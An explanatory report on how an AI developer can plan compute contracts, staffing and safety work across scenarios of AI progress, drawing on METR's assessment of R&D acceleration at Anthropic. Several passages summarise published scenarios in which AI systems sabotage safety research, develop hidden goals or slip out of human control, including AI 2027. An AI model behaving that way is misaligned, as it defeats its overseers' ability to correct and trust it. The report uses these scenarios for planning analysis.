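# How an AI developer can plan for several possible rates of AI progress and divide its resources among them

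## What must an AI developer decide before it knows how fast AI will improve?

An AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that builds large general-purpose AI models and sells the use of them. It must commit much of its money, staff time and computing capacity (compute) one to several years before it gets any use from them. In that time, AI might improve a great deal or hardly at all, and customers might adopt it quickly or slowly. A developer that plans for one rate of progress and gets another can end up with chips it cannot pay for, customers it cannot serve, or a model it does not know how to make safe.

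### What the compute is for

Training produces a model by using chips to adjust billions of numbers inside it, called weights, until it does well on a vast stock of examples. Before a big training run, researchers do many experiments, most of them smaller, to find out which ideas are worth the cost. Inference means running the trained model for customers or the developer's own staff.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The shares were 12.3% and 22.6% at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. The sample is small and the error bars are wide, but all three companies spent most of their research money on other work, including experiments, artificial training data and models they never released. Developers also need compute for inference. Epoch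 AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI's 2025 compute was split roughly evenly between research and inference.

The same chips can do most of these jobs. Anthropic runs its compute as one pool for all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which draws on the company's IPO prospectus. So a developer can reassign its chips fairly late, but changing how many it has is much harder.

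### Lead times, and what a developer can undo

Lead time is the time between committing a resource and being able to use it. For compute, it depends on the size of the order. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates that a developer can rent a few hundred or a few thousand chips within days, while buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. It estimates one to two years for a new data centre costing around $3 billion, two to three for a very large one with its own power plant, and four to five for a new cutting-edge chip factory. As a rule of thumb, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year, so a developer has to make its largest commitments earliest, when it knows least about how fast AI will improve.

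Estimates of how long it takes to build a data center vary. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, while GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range, also from Epoch AI, of just over a year to about 3.6 years. Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, gives 18 to 24 months for the building's shell but an average American wait of four years for electricity. These figures can all be right if the biggest builders choose sites with available power or supply their own, which seems likely. xAI was an outlier, finishing its Colossus data center in 122 days. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent from companies that build, so the lead time that matters to them is how far ahead they have to sign contracts. Tom's Hardware puts this at 12 to 18 months for Anthropic.

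Long lead times matter more because the developer often can't cancel. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's amended prospectus lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. Many of Anthropic's customers, however, can leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

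| Decision | Rough lead time | How far the developer can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Renting a few thousand chips | Days | Almost fully; the rental runs out in weeks or months |
| Large compute contract or data centre | 1–3 years | Poorly; many contracts bind for five years or more |
| Final training run | Months from start to released model | It can stop the run, but the compute already used is gone |
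| Research direction | Months to years before results | Staff and chips can move; expertise in the abandoned line fades |
| Hiring | Months for one person, years for a specialist team | Cutting is quick, rebuilding slow |
| Safety and security work | Months to years | Cutting is quick, rebuilding slow; some failures are permanent |

Published estimates support the compute rows. The other rows are order-of-magnitude estimates, since developers publish little about how long it takes them to build a team or pursue a line of research. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that research programmes take years to mature and that stopping and starting them with each new estimate of AI's arrival is costly. They were writing about national policy, but a company faces the same problem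 on a smaller scale.

In the last two rows, spending is easier to change in one direction than the other, which budgets tend to hide. A manager can disband a security team in a week but may need two years to build an equally good one. If thieves copy a model's weights in the meantime, no later spending will get the copy back. A compute contract, by contrast, is easy to enter and hard to leave.

### Why waiting is also a decision

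A developer that puts off large commitments until the rate of progress becomes clearer may be unable to meet demand. Suppose it has 100 units of demand today and just enough chips to serve it. If demand triples each year and new capacity takes 18 months to arrive, demand will have grown by a factor of 3^1.5, or about 5.2, to about 520 units by the time chips ordered today are delivered.

Suppose the developer waits a year to check that demand is really tripling each year before ordering chips. The chips arrive in month 30, when demand is 3^2.5 times the starting level, or about 1,560 units. If it had ordered at the start, the new chips would have been running from month 18. Between months 18 and 30, it has only its original 100 units, and the share of demand it can serve falls from 19% to 6%. By then, competitors have probably taken most of its customers.

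Ordering at once has its own price. If the developer orders enough for 520 units and demand only doubles each year, it will have 283 units of demand at delivery and 46% of its capacity will stand idle. If demand stays flat, 81% will. The longer the lead time, the more a modest disagreement about growth matters:

| Lead time | Demand if it doubles yearly | Demand if it triples yearly | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
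| 6 months | 141 | 173 | 1.2 |
| 18 months | 283 | 520 | 1.8 |
| 3 years | 800 | 2,700 | 3.4 |

Tripling in a year is a realistic rate. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing capacity, measured in electrical power, grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. These figures measure supply, not demand, but OpenAI probably expected to use the capacity it added.

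A developer can make this choice less risky. If it has too few chips, it can rent more for a while at a higher price per unit, as Anthropic does. It can also order in steps and check the returns on each before taking the next, which Epoch AI expects investors to insist on. But no one can see what a step earned until it has been built and put to use, and that takes longer as the steps get bigger.

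### Three unknowns

People who argue about how fast AI is moving are often arguing about different things. A developer has to keep at least three apart.

One question is how fast AI models will become more capable. Sarma and colleagues find that researchers disagree about whether larger versions of present methods will be enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the study defines as systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Researchers also disagree, separately, about how quickly AI would improve after that, once it could do much of the work of AI research.

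Another uncertainty is diffusion, the spread of AI into paid use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is much less sure about this than about capability. Fortune (2026) quotes him as believing that a "country of geniuses" in a data centre could exist within one to two years, but not knowing how many years later trillions in revenue would follow. In the same interview, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that even if an AI could in principle invent a cure for every disease, someone would still have to do the biology, manufacture the drugs and get them past regulators. He noted that the world has not quite eliminated polio despite having had a vaccine for decades. Amodei expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly.

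The remaining unknown is how hard it is to make AI systems safe, which means getting a model to reliably do what its developer intends and knowing that it does. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI strategy, treats this difficulty as a separate dimension and borrows three scenarios for it from an earlier Anthropic document: optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic. In the pessimistic scenario, safety research fails to make the systems safe, and its main use is to produce convincing evidence of that failure.

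The combination of answers matters more than each answer alone. If capability improves quickly but diffusion is slow, a developer has very capable models but must pay for compute before the revenue arrives. Ordinary models can sell very well if diffusion is fast, even when capability improves slowly. Convergence Analysis makes a similar point about safety. Someone who would normally prefer AGI to take twenty years rather than five might prefer five if making it safe turned out to be easy.

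Researchers disagree about how closely capability and diffusion are linked. Some expect highly capable systems to solve their own deployment problems by adapting to each customer and learning on the job, so revenue would follow capability closely. Others point to liability, regulation and slow-moving organisations, which remain obstacles even when models become more capable. A developer cannot settle this from its current sales, because the dispute is about more capable future models.

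A developer can at least identify which unknown each decision depends on. The capacity it needs to serve customers depends on how quickly they adopt AI, while the protection it needs against dangerous uses depends on what the models can do. As Sarma and colleagues observe, a model that can help design a pathogen is a concern once it exists, whether or not anyone can buy it. A developer that mistook slow sales for slow progress would therefore delay its security work just when it was needed.

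### Forecasts, scenarios and plans

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a date and a probability. For example, a forecast might give a 60% chance that AI systems will run month-long software projects unaided by the end of 2028. Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of capability are called timelines. A scenario is a consistent account of one way AI capability could develop. A developer can use it to test plans without believing it will come true, as the oil company Shell did with energy scenarios. A plan is a set of decisions, such as how many chips to acquire, how many people to hire, and when to do each.

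A developer can consider several scenarios at once, but it can run its business on only one budget and schedule. These form its mainline plan, which is based on one stated set of assumptions. The developer can also fund hedges, which do little for the mainline plan but limit the loss if another scenario comes true. It can set triggers in advance, which are observations that will require it to review or change the plan. Sarma and colleagues compare this approach to defence planning, where officials prepare for a serious contingency without first agreeing on how likely it is.

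Planning for the best forecast works well enough for many business problems. A car insurer does not know who will crash next year, but it can work out the odds from its long records. Economists call this risk. Deep uncertainty is the harder situation in which people cannot agree on the probabilities, or on the model of the world used to calculate them.

AI progress looks like a case of deep uncertainty. The Forecasting Research Institute once had experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction) debate the dangers of AI for months, with incentives to persuade one another. According to Convergence Analysis, the two groups' estimates failed to converge. Sarma and colleagues report that even people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Forecasts can also depend heavily on how the question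 is worded. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, but the median date for the full automation of labour, which sounds like nearly the same thing, was 2116.

Any developer that signs a contract is betting on how AI will progress, so it seems reasonable to write down the odds. But deep uncertainty limits how much a plan should depend on those estimates. A plan is poor if it would be very profitable given a 30% chance of self-improving AI but would ruin the company given a 20% chance, and the company's own staff cannot agree on which estimate is right.

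### Three scenarios and their starting probabilities

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes three futures that a developer can conveniently plan around. In the *stall* scenario, progress flattens. In *compounding gains*, AI does a growing share of research and speeds it up, but people still choose the directions and judge the results; a company of 100 might do the work of 10,000. In *self-improvement*, AI systems design and build more capable successors without people directing the work, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely and includes it for completeness. It thinks the evidence points towards compounding gains, but that self-improvement could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

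To make calculation possible, suppose a developer starts with these probabilities:

| Scenario | Starting probability |
|---|---|
| Stall | 0.2 |
| Compounding gains | 0.5 |
| Self-improvement | 0.3 |

The numbers are invented. They are not Anthropic's or an average of anyone's forecasts. A reader who thinks the chance of a stall is much higher than one in five can use a different figure and see whether the developer's best choice changes.

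All three scenarios describe capability and leave the other two unknowns open. If progress stalls, customers might still keep adopting existing models for years, and revenue might keep growing. In the self-improvement scenario, a developer might keep its best systems for its own research and see little of the gain in its sales, even though the safety problem is already at its hardest.

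## Which scenarios should a developer plan for, and how are they built?

To plan for a stall, compounding gains or self-improvement, a developer needs to know what would drive each scenario and what could stop it. Anthropic explains its view of both in *When AI builds itself*, published through the Anthropic Institute, its division that studies AI's wider effects. Governments and research groups have defined different scenarios, and some of the differences matter to a company about to sign a contract for chips.

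### The data behind Anthropic's three futures

Anthropic's case rests largely on records of how its own staff use Claude, its family of models. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic concedes that counting lines overstates the gain. In March, 130 research staff compared their output using the model Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without AI, and their median estimate was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

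Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

Claude has also worked on a more open-ended problem, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored each attempt by how much it closed the gap between what the weak supervisor could do alone and what the strong model could do when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring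 rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

Judgement about what to try next is harder to measure. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, compared the models' suggestions with the researchers' choices. It rated the suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. So Claude can often catch a mistake, but these results are poor evidence that it could run a research programme.

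All of this evidence comes from a company measuring its own product, sometimes using that product as the judge. Even if the data are accurate, they give strong evidence about AI's ability to carry out research but weak evidence about its ability to choose what to research. The ability to choose distinguishes self-improvement from compounding gains.

### What would drive each future, and what could stop it

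Progress could stall if what looks like exponential growth is the early part of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. More data and compute might not produce the judgement that makes a great researcher, and developers would then need a new idea, perhaps a replacement for the Transformer, the network design behind all of today's leading models. Progress could also stall for lack of electricity, chips or fast enough connections between chips, or because an outside shock cut the supply. Even then, existing AI would keep spreading, and Anthropic expects that a company of 100 people could increasingly do the work of 1,000.

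Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because every capability it can measure has stayed on the same curve, and the outside evaluator METR finds that progress is speeding up. This evidence is a fair reply to the S-curve argument but a weaker one to the supply argument, because a power shortage or a blockade could stop progress without first affecting test scores.

Compounding gains, the future that Anthropic thinks most likely, need no breakthrough in judgement, because each improvement in the tools speeds up the next. The limit is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing: the slow parts of a process cap how far the fast parts can speed it up. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

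1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If 90% of the work goes ten times faster and people do the rest at their old speed, the overall gain is 5.3-fold. If that 90% were instantaneous, the gain would still be only tenfold. For the hundredfold gain that Anthropic suggests, the part people do at their old speed would have to shrink to 1% of the original work or less. Anthropic has already encountered this bottleneck, as its staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it and have more new ideas than they can pursue.

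Under self-improvement, the pace of AI development would depend on how much compute the AI systems had and how quickly they found more efficient methods, while people mostly oversaw and verified the work. Anthropic calls this scenario plausible, and it is the one where Anthropic is least certain about safety. Well-behaved models might solve problems that human researchers could not, or might even stop development if they found no solution. Or the rare misbehaviour in present models could grow with each generation until people lost control. Amdahl's law would still hold outside the laboratory, where steps that AI could not speed up would limit overall progress. For example, finding out what a drug does over decades of use would still take decades, however intelligent the AI was.

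The illustrative developer's probabilities are in the same order as Anthropic's wording, though a reader could fit many other numbers to "plausible".

### How others divide the future

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers British officials five scenarios on three trajectories, in which progress by 2030 has slowed, continued or taken off. The trajectories match Anthropic's futures fairly well, except that even the slowest leads to systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. The British set adds different scenarios within the same trajectory.

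Two of its scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, have the same low score for capability. In Slow Burn, companies restrict what AI may do, the economy gains little, and the AI market has a correction in 2028. In Open Frontier, people use AI much more, but many turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These are cheaper and nearly as good, so the value of the leading developers falls. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that its sales will grow if AI spreads while progress stalls, because the revenue may go to others.

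The middle trajectory has two scenarios: Augmented Growth, in which people stay involved in most tasks, and Transformation Economy, in which AI takes over people's tasks on a large scale. The fastest trajectory has one scenario, Take-Off, in which AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks from 2029 and has developed hidden goals during training.

In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote five more scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. Each has two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in whether automated research makes progress fast or gradual, and whether one developer dominates or several compete. In the Centre's web edition, *The future of AI*, the Plateau story centers on a decision much like a real developer's. In 2027 the leading company stakes everything on a training run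 five times larger than that of any public model. In one ending the model is barely better and funding for the industry collapses. In the other the run succeeds, a rival soon releases the weights of an equally good model, and criminals use it for a wave of cyberattacks.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) instead tells a single, detailed story. An invented company, OpenBrain, comes close to automating all its coding early in 2027. China steals its model, and within about a year AI research done by AI leads to superintelligence, meaning systems much better than the best people at every cognitive task. Staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. If they race on, the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. If they slow down, they have a few months to switch to a safer design, which they do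 successfully.

Each specific claim in the story makes the whole less likely to come true, a drawback that Eli Lifland, one of the authors, discusses in the podcast interview AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). But choosing the most likely event at every step produces a future that is too calm. Suppose that each month has a 3% chance of something extraordinary. The best guess for any one month is that nothing extraordinary happens, yet the chance of three years passing without such an event is 0.97^36, or about one in three.

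Others can check a detailed scenario against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. A developer could check its own scenarios each year in the same way if it writes down numbers at the start.

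Such a story is hard to keep up to date. Lifland recalls that the team could easily adjust the compute figures, but moving the whole story back a year would have meant so much rewriting that they made few such changes. The authors' timelines lengthened during 2025 and shortened again in early 2026, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked with them. Even at publication, 2027 was their single most likely year but their median dates were later, so a company that based its budget on the title would have misread their views.

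| Source | Futures | What separates them | Likelihood given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | How much of AI research AI takes over | In words only |
| Government Office for Science | 5, on 3 trajectories | Six uncertainties, capability first | None |
| Centre for Future Generations | 5, with 2 endings each | Speed of progress; how many developers lead | None |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | 1, with 2 endings | A vote on whether to slow down | 2027 as the likeliest year |

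### Three futures for diffusion

Most of these scenarios are mainly about what AI can do, but developers earn money from what people use it for. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, published in September 2026, deals with use directly. It describes scenarios of modest, substantial and extreme change in the American economy by 2030. In the modest scenario, AI matters about as much as the internet did. In the substantial one, the economy grows at twice its normal rate. In the extreme one, growth reaches 15% a year, probably because AI improves itself and businesses adopt it quickly.

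The model behind these scenarios comes from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). At its core, it multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by diffusion, which is how often people use AI when one of those tasks comes up. This gives the share of all work done with AI.

| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
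| Tasks AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion across those tasks | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Work done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the three scenarios, and their values for 2030 are assumptions. The mid-2026 figures are also rough. The 14% comes from records of how people use Claude, and the 10% is a judgement based on a government survey of firms.

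Capability and diffusion rise together across the three futures, so none of them combines fast capability progress with slow diffusion. A developer can add this scenario by combining the extreme future's figure for tasks (50%) with the modest future's figure for diffusion (20%), so that people do 10% of all work with AI. Demand would be close to that in the substantial future, where the share is 12%, but the developer would hold models that could affect half the tasks in the economy and would need to do the security work they require.

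Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who leads the institute that published the research, expects something like this missing combination. He predicts in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that AI will keep improving very fast but will enter the economy more slowly than people think.

More use does not guarantee more revenue either. *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) cites figures from Ramp, a company that tracks business spending. Between March and September 2026, the price of a million tokens, the small chunks of text by which developers bill, fell from about $1.15 to $0.68. Customers would have needed to use about 70% more tokens to keep revenue level. The share of businesses paying for AI rose by only 0.4 percentage points in August, to 56.1%.

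### How to build a set of scenarios

A developer could use one of these sets of scenarios, but most are meant for governments, which have different decisions to make, so the method used to build them is more useful to a developer than the scenarios themselves.

Building scenarios begins with choosing the drivers, the few uncertain things that would most change what the developer should do. The Centre for Future Generations listed 25 candidates and kept nine. It dropped those that were mainly causes of something else on the list, such as a shortage of chips, and those that were mainly effects, such as job losses. Keeping them would have counted the same uncertainty twice. The Government Office for Science made a similar correction in 2026, when it separated how widely people use AI from how many jobs AI displaces, because one can change without the other.

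Next, the developer combines the drivers in every possible way. The number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. Nine yes-or-no drivers give 2^9, or 512, combinations. The British team started with five drivers in 2023, which gave 32 combinations.

Planners then discard most combinations, some because they contradict themselves. The Centre defines a clear front-runner as at least a year ahead of everyone else, and a narrow American lead as less than a year over China, so an American company cannot be a clear front-runner while the American lead is narrow. Other combinations are implausible. The Centre rejected an arms race without automated AI research because it judged that governments would not make AI a top security priority unless it was improving very fast. It checked drivers two or three at a time, which is much quicker than reading 512 descriptions. The British team cut its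 32 combinations to 13 with similar checks, and its experts voted for the final five.

A developer can build scenarios by combining three variables: capability (stall, compounding gains or self-improvement), diffusion (fast or slow), and a binding government limit on training (yes or no). This gives 12 combinations. An effective limit rules out self-improvement, which removes two. A limit during a stall would mostly forbid training runs that were no longer worth paying for, so the developer can merge those two combinations with the stalls that have no limit, which leaves eight scenarios.

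The developer should write out each remaining scenario year by year, including what the models can do, how much customers pay, how many chips are in use and what rivals are doing. The Centre started related scenarios the same way and had them diverge at a particular event. This helps a developer because the divergence has a date. If two scenarios look identical until the middle of 2028, for example, a developer that must order chips in 2027 won't yet know which one it is in.

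Writing out a scenario also exposes gaps that someone choosing from a grid of options would miss. The *AI 2027* team tried to write an ending in which the world slowed down long enough to solve the safety problem properly, rather than getting lucky and solving it in two or three months. Lifland says they could not find political assumptions that seemed realistic for this ending.

Finally, the developer keeps only scenarios that would change a decision. It can ask what it would do differently if it knew a candidate scenario was coming rather than one already in the set. Slow diffusion passes this test easily, because demand growth determines how many chips to order. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy mostly fail it. They differ greatly in how many people lose their jobs, which is vital to a labour ministry but has little effect on how many chips the developer orders.

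The choice of scenarios therefore depends heavily on who is planning. The Centre left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because these futures gave policymakers less to prepare for, not because it thought them unlikely. But for a company that sells access to closed models, free competition from such models would be one of the more important possibilities.

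### Are three scenarios enough?

Planners usually use three scenarios, and the risk is that everyone picks the middle one. When scenarios run from small to large, the outer two look like the limits of what is possible and the middle one looks like the forecast. Anthropic's economic futures have this problem. Some economists who read a draft thought the extreme future was better treated as a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one already understated the data. Someone who accepts both objections is left with the middle future, even though neither objection supports it.

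A result in the middle can also hide disagreement about how to get there. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults and fed the median answers into their model, which gave an economy close to the substantial future. The median answer on capability was 44% of tasks, near the extreme future's 50%, but the median on how much AI would do alone rather than alongside a person was 47%, slightly below the modest future's figure. A developer's managers could likewise agree on "the middle case" while one expected weak models that everyone used and another expected highly capable models that hardly anyone used.

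In the illustrative figures, compounding gains is both the middle scenario and the most likely one, but with a probability of 0.5 it is as likely to be wrong as right. Naming scenarios after mechanisms, as "stall", "compounding gains" and "self-improvement" do, makes it slightly easier to avoid defaulting to the middle, because it is harder to compromise between mechanisms than between "modest" and "extreme". Using an even number of scenarios helps more, because there is no middle one to choose.

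Fast capability with slow revenue is the strongest candidate for the fourth scenario, because a developer would have to pay for both compute and security before the income arrived. The published sets seem to omit it for simplicity, not because evidence rules it out. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that better AI gets more use, but lists as a limitation that high capability could coexist with low adoption. In 2025 the opposite happened, with revenue slightly beating the *AI 2027* forecast while capability fell behind it. One year is weak evidence, but it is a reason for a developer to test its plans against this scenario without treating it as the expected outcome.

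The other candidate is a regulated slowdown, in which governments limit training while models are still improving. In the Centre's Diplomacy scenario, it follows two alarming incidents and leads either to a worldwide licensing system or to a pause that starts to break down. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, but does not predict that they will. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In a regulated slowdown, a developer would have chips that it had ordered for training but could no longer use for it, though it could use many of them to serve customers.

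Published scenario sets tend to leave out political limits. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) notes that the three economic futures omit opposition to data centres and demands for a pause. The British scenarios deliberately exclude British government action so that officials can use them to test policies. A company has no such reason to exclude government action, because for a company it is an outside event that could affect its plans.

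However, each added scenario makes the set harder to build and use. The Centre aimed for no more than ten scenarios so as not to overwhelm its readers, and still needed about eight months to build and revise them. A developer also has to tell its scenarios apart as evidence comes in, and the number of pairs to compare grows faster than the number of scenarios. Three scenarios make three pairs, five make ten, and ten make 45. With ten scenarios, the average probability is only 0.1, low enough for a busy manager to dismiss each one in turn.

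A reasonable compromise is to keep three scenarios of capability and test how each would change if revenue came in slowly. The developer can also test how the compounding gains scenario would change if governments restricted training. Slow revenue then needs no probability of its own, because it is treated as a variation of each scenario. If the test shows that the developer would run out of money, slow revenue should become a full scenario with its own year-by-year account.

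## How well can a developer tell which scenario it is in?

For a while, the three scenarios look much the same from inside a developer. In each, this year's models beat last year's, and engineers say that AI helps them. The scenarios differ later in whether progress fades or speeds up and in how much of the research people still direct. Sarma and colleagues consider how much AI speeds up AI research to be the leading indicator most relevant to sudden gains in capability, and they think developers are best placed to track it. In late 2026, an outside group finished eleven weeks of measuring this speedup at Anthropic.

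### A doubling at Anthropic

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on training, compute, headcount, AI use and the test scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

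The main published measure of progress is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines results from many tests into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's successive models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the newer rate, Anthropic makes roughly as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

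METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence it could not publish. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. This range is sensibly wider than the confidence interval, which accounts for scatter around the fitted line but not for the possibility that the wrong line was fitted.

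The estimate depends on the choice of line. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. Anthropic may have been catching up after a slow start, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, by a different route. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, he argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability, and that the trend looks less steep after allowing for that jump. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had left in. That is a fair defence of METR, but it means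 outsiders can check only the test scores, which are the weaker part of the case.

For planning, the cause of the speed-up matters at least as much as its size. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Hiring, a research breakthrough or something else may have started the acceleration in late 2025, but these don't explain well why it has lasted. METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic went from one unit of progress a year to two, AI supplied 0.8 of the extra unit. The acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, which fits this guess, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%.

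AI still contributes mostly by assisting people. Anthropic's staff told METR that fully autonomous contributions were not yet the main source of progress, though METR saw signs that they would soon play a larger part. 80,000 Hours reports that, by Anthropic's count, Claude did almost none of the company's research work from start to finish early in 2026 but about a quarter of it in August, under human supervision. This looks like compounding gains, with some movement towards self-improvement.

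### Why staff estimates count for little

The study's most dramatic and least reliable figure comes from informal Slack polls, in which employees using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and an individual's speed-up is not the same as the company's.

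Amdahl's law shows how large the second problem can be. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest as it was, all the work together would go only about twice as fast. So the employees could be right about the tasks they had in mind even if the company's rate of progress only doubled.

METR has reason to distrust self-reports. In its trial of early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI (interval 2% to 39%). METR (2026) later tried to repeat the measurement, but it had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. METR thinks AI probably did speed programmers up by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. When Anthropic used a staff survey to support its February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample,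 coarse questions and framing.

Counting output instead of asking people also has problems. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer. He argued that if each line was as good as one written before 2025, every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree. Anthropic's own caveat about counting lines weakens the assumption of equal quality, on which his argument most depends.

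### What Anthropic redacted, and what METR doubts

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could describe the important gaps in general terms but could not show the evidence, so it says the public must rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster. He also wrote that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

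His uncertainty is significant because he can see all the evidence. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. A rival developer is in a worse position, because it has only its own data and one informed opinion about Anthropic's.

METR gives reasons it might be wrong in either direction. It may have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates have risen again recently and the index has at times lagged behind real-world effects. Or it may have overestimated the acceleration, because the index favours tasks with easily verified answers or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. METR found no shortage of compute, data or algorithmic ideas that seemed likely to hold back progress over the next 12 months. This is only weak evidence against an early stall, because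 METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the eleven weeks.

Precision matters most when a company has tied a decision to a number. Anthropic had set a threshold of two years of progress in one year, and in August it reported a speed-up below that. According to 80,000 Hours, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the company's private figures. An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic has since said in its IPO filing that it has crossed the threshold.

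### Why other findings differ

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

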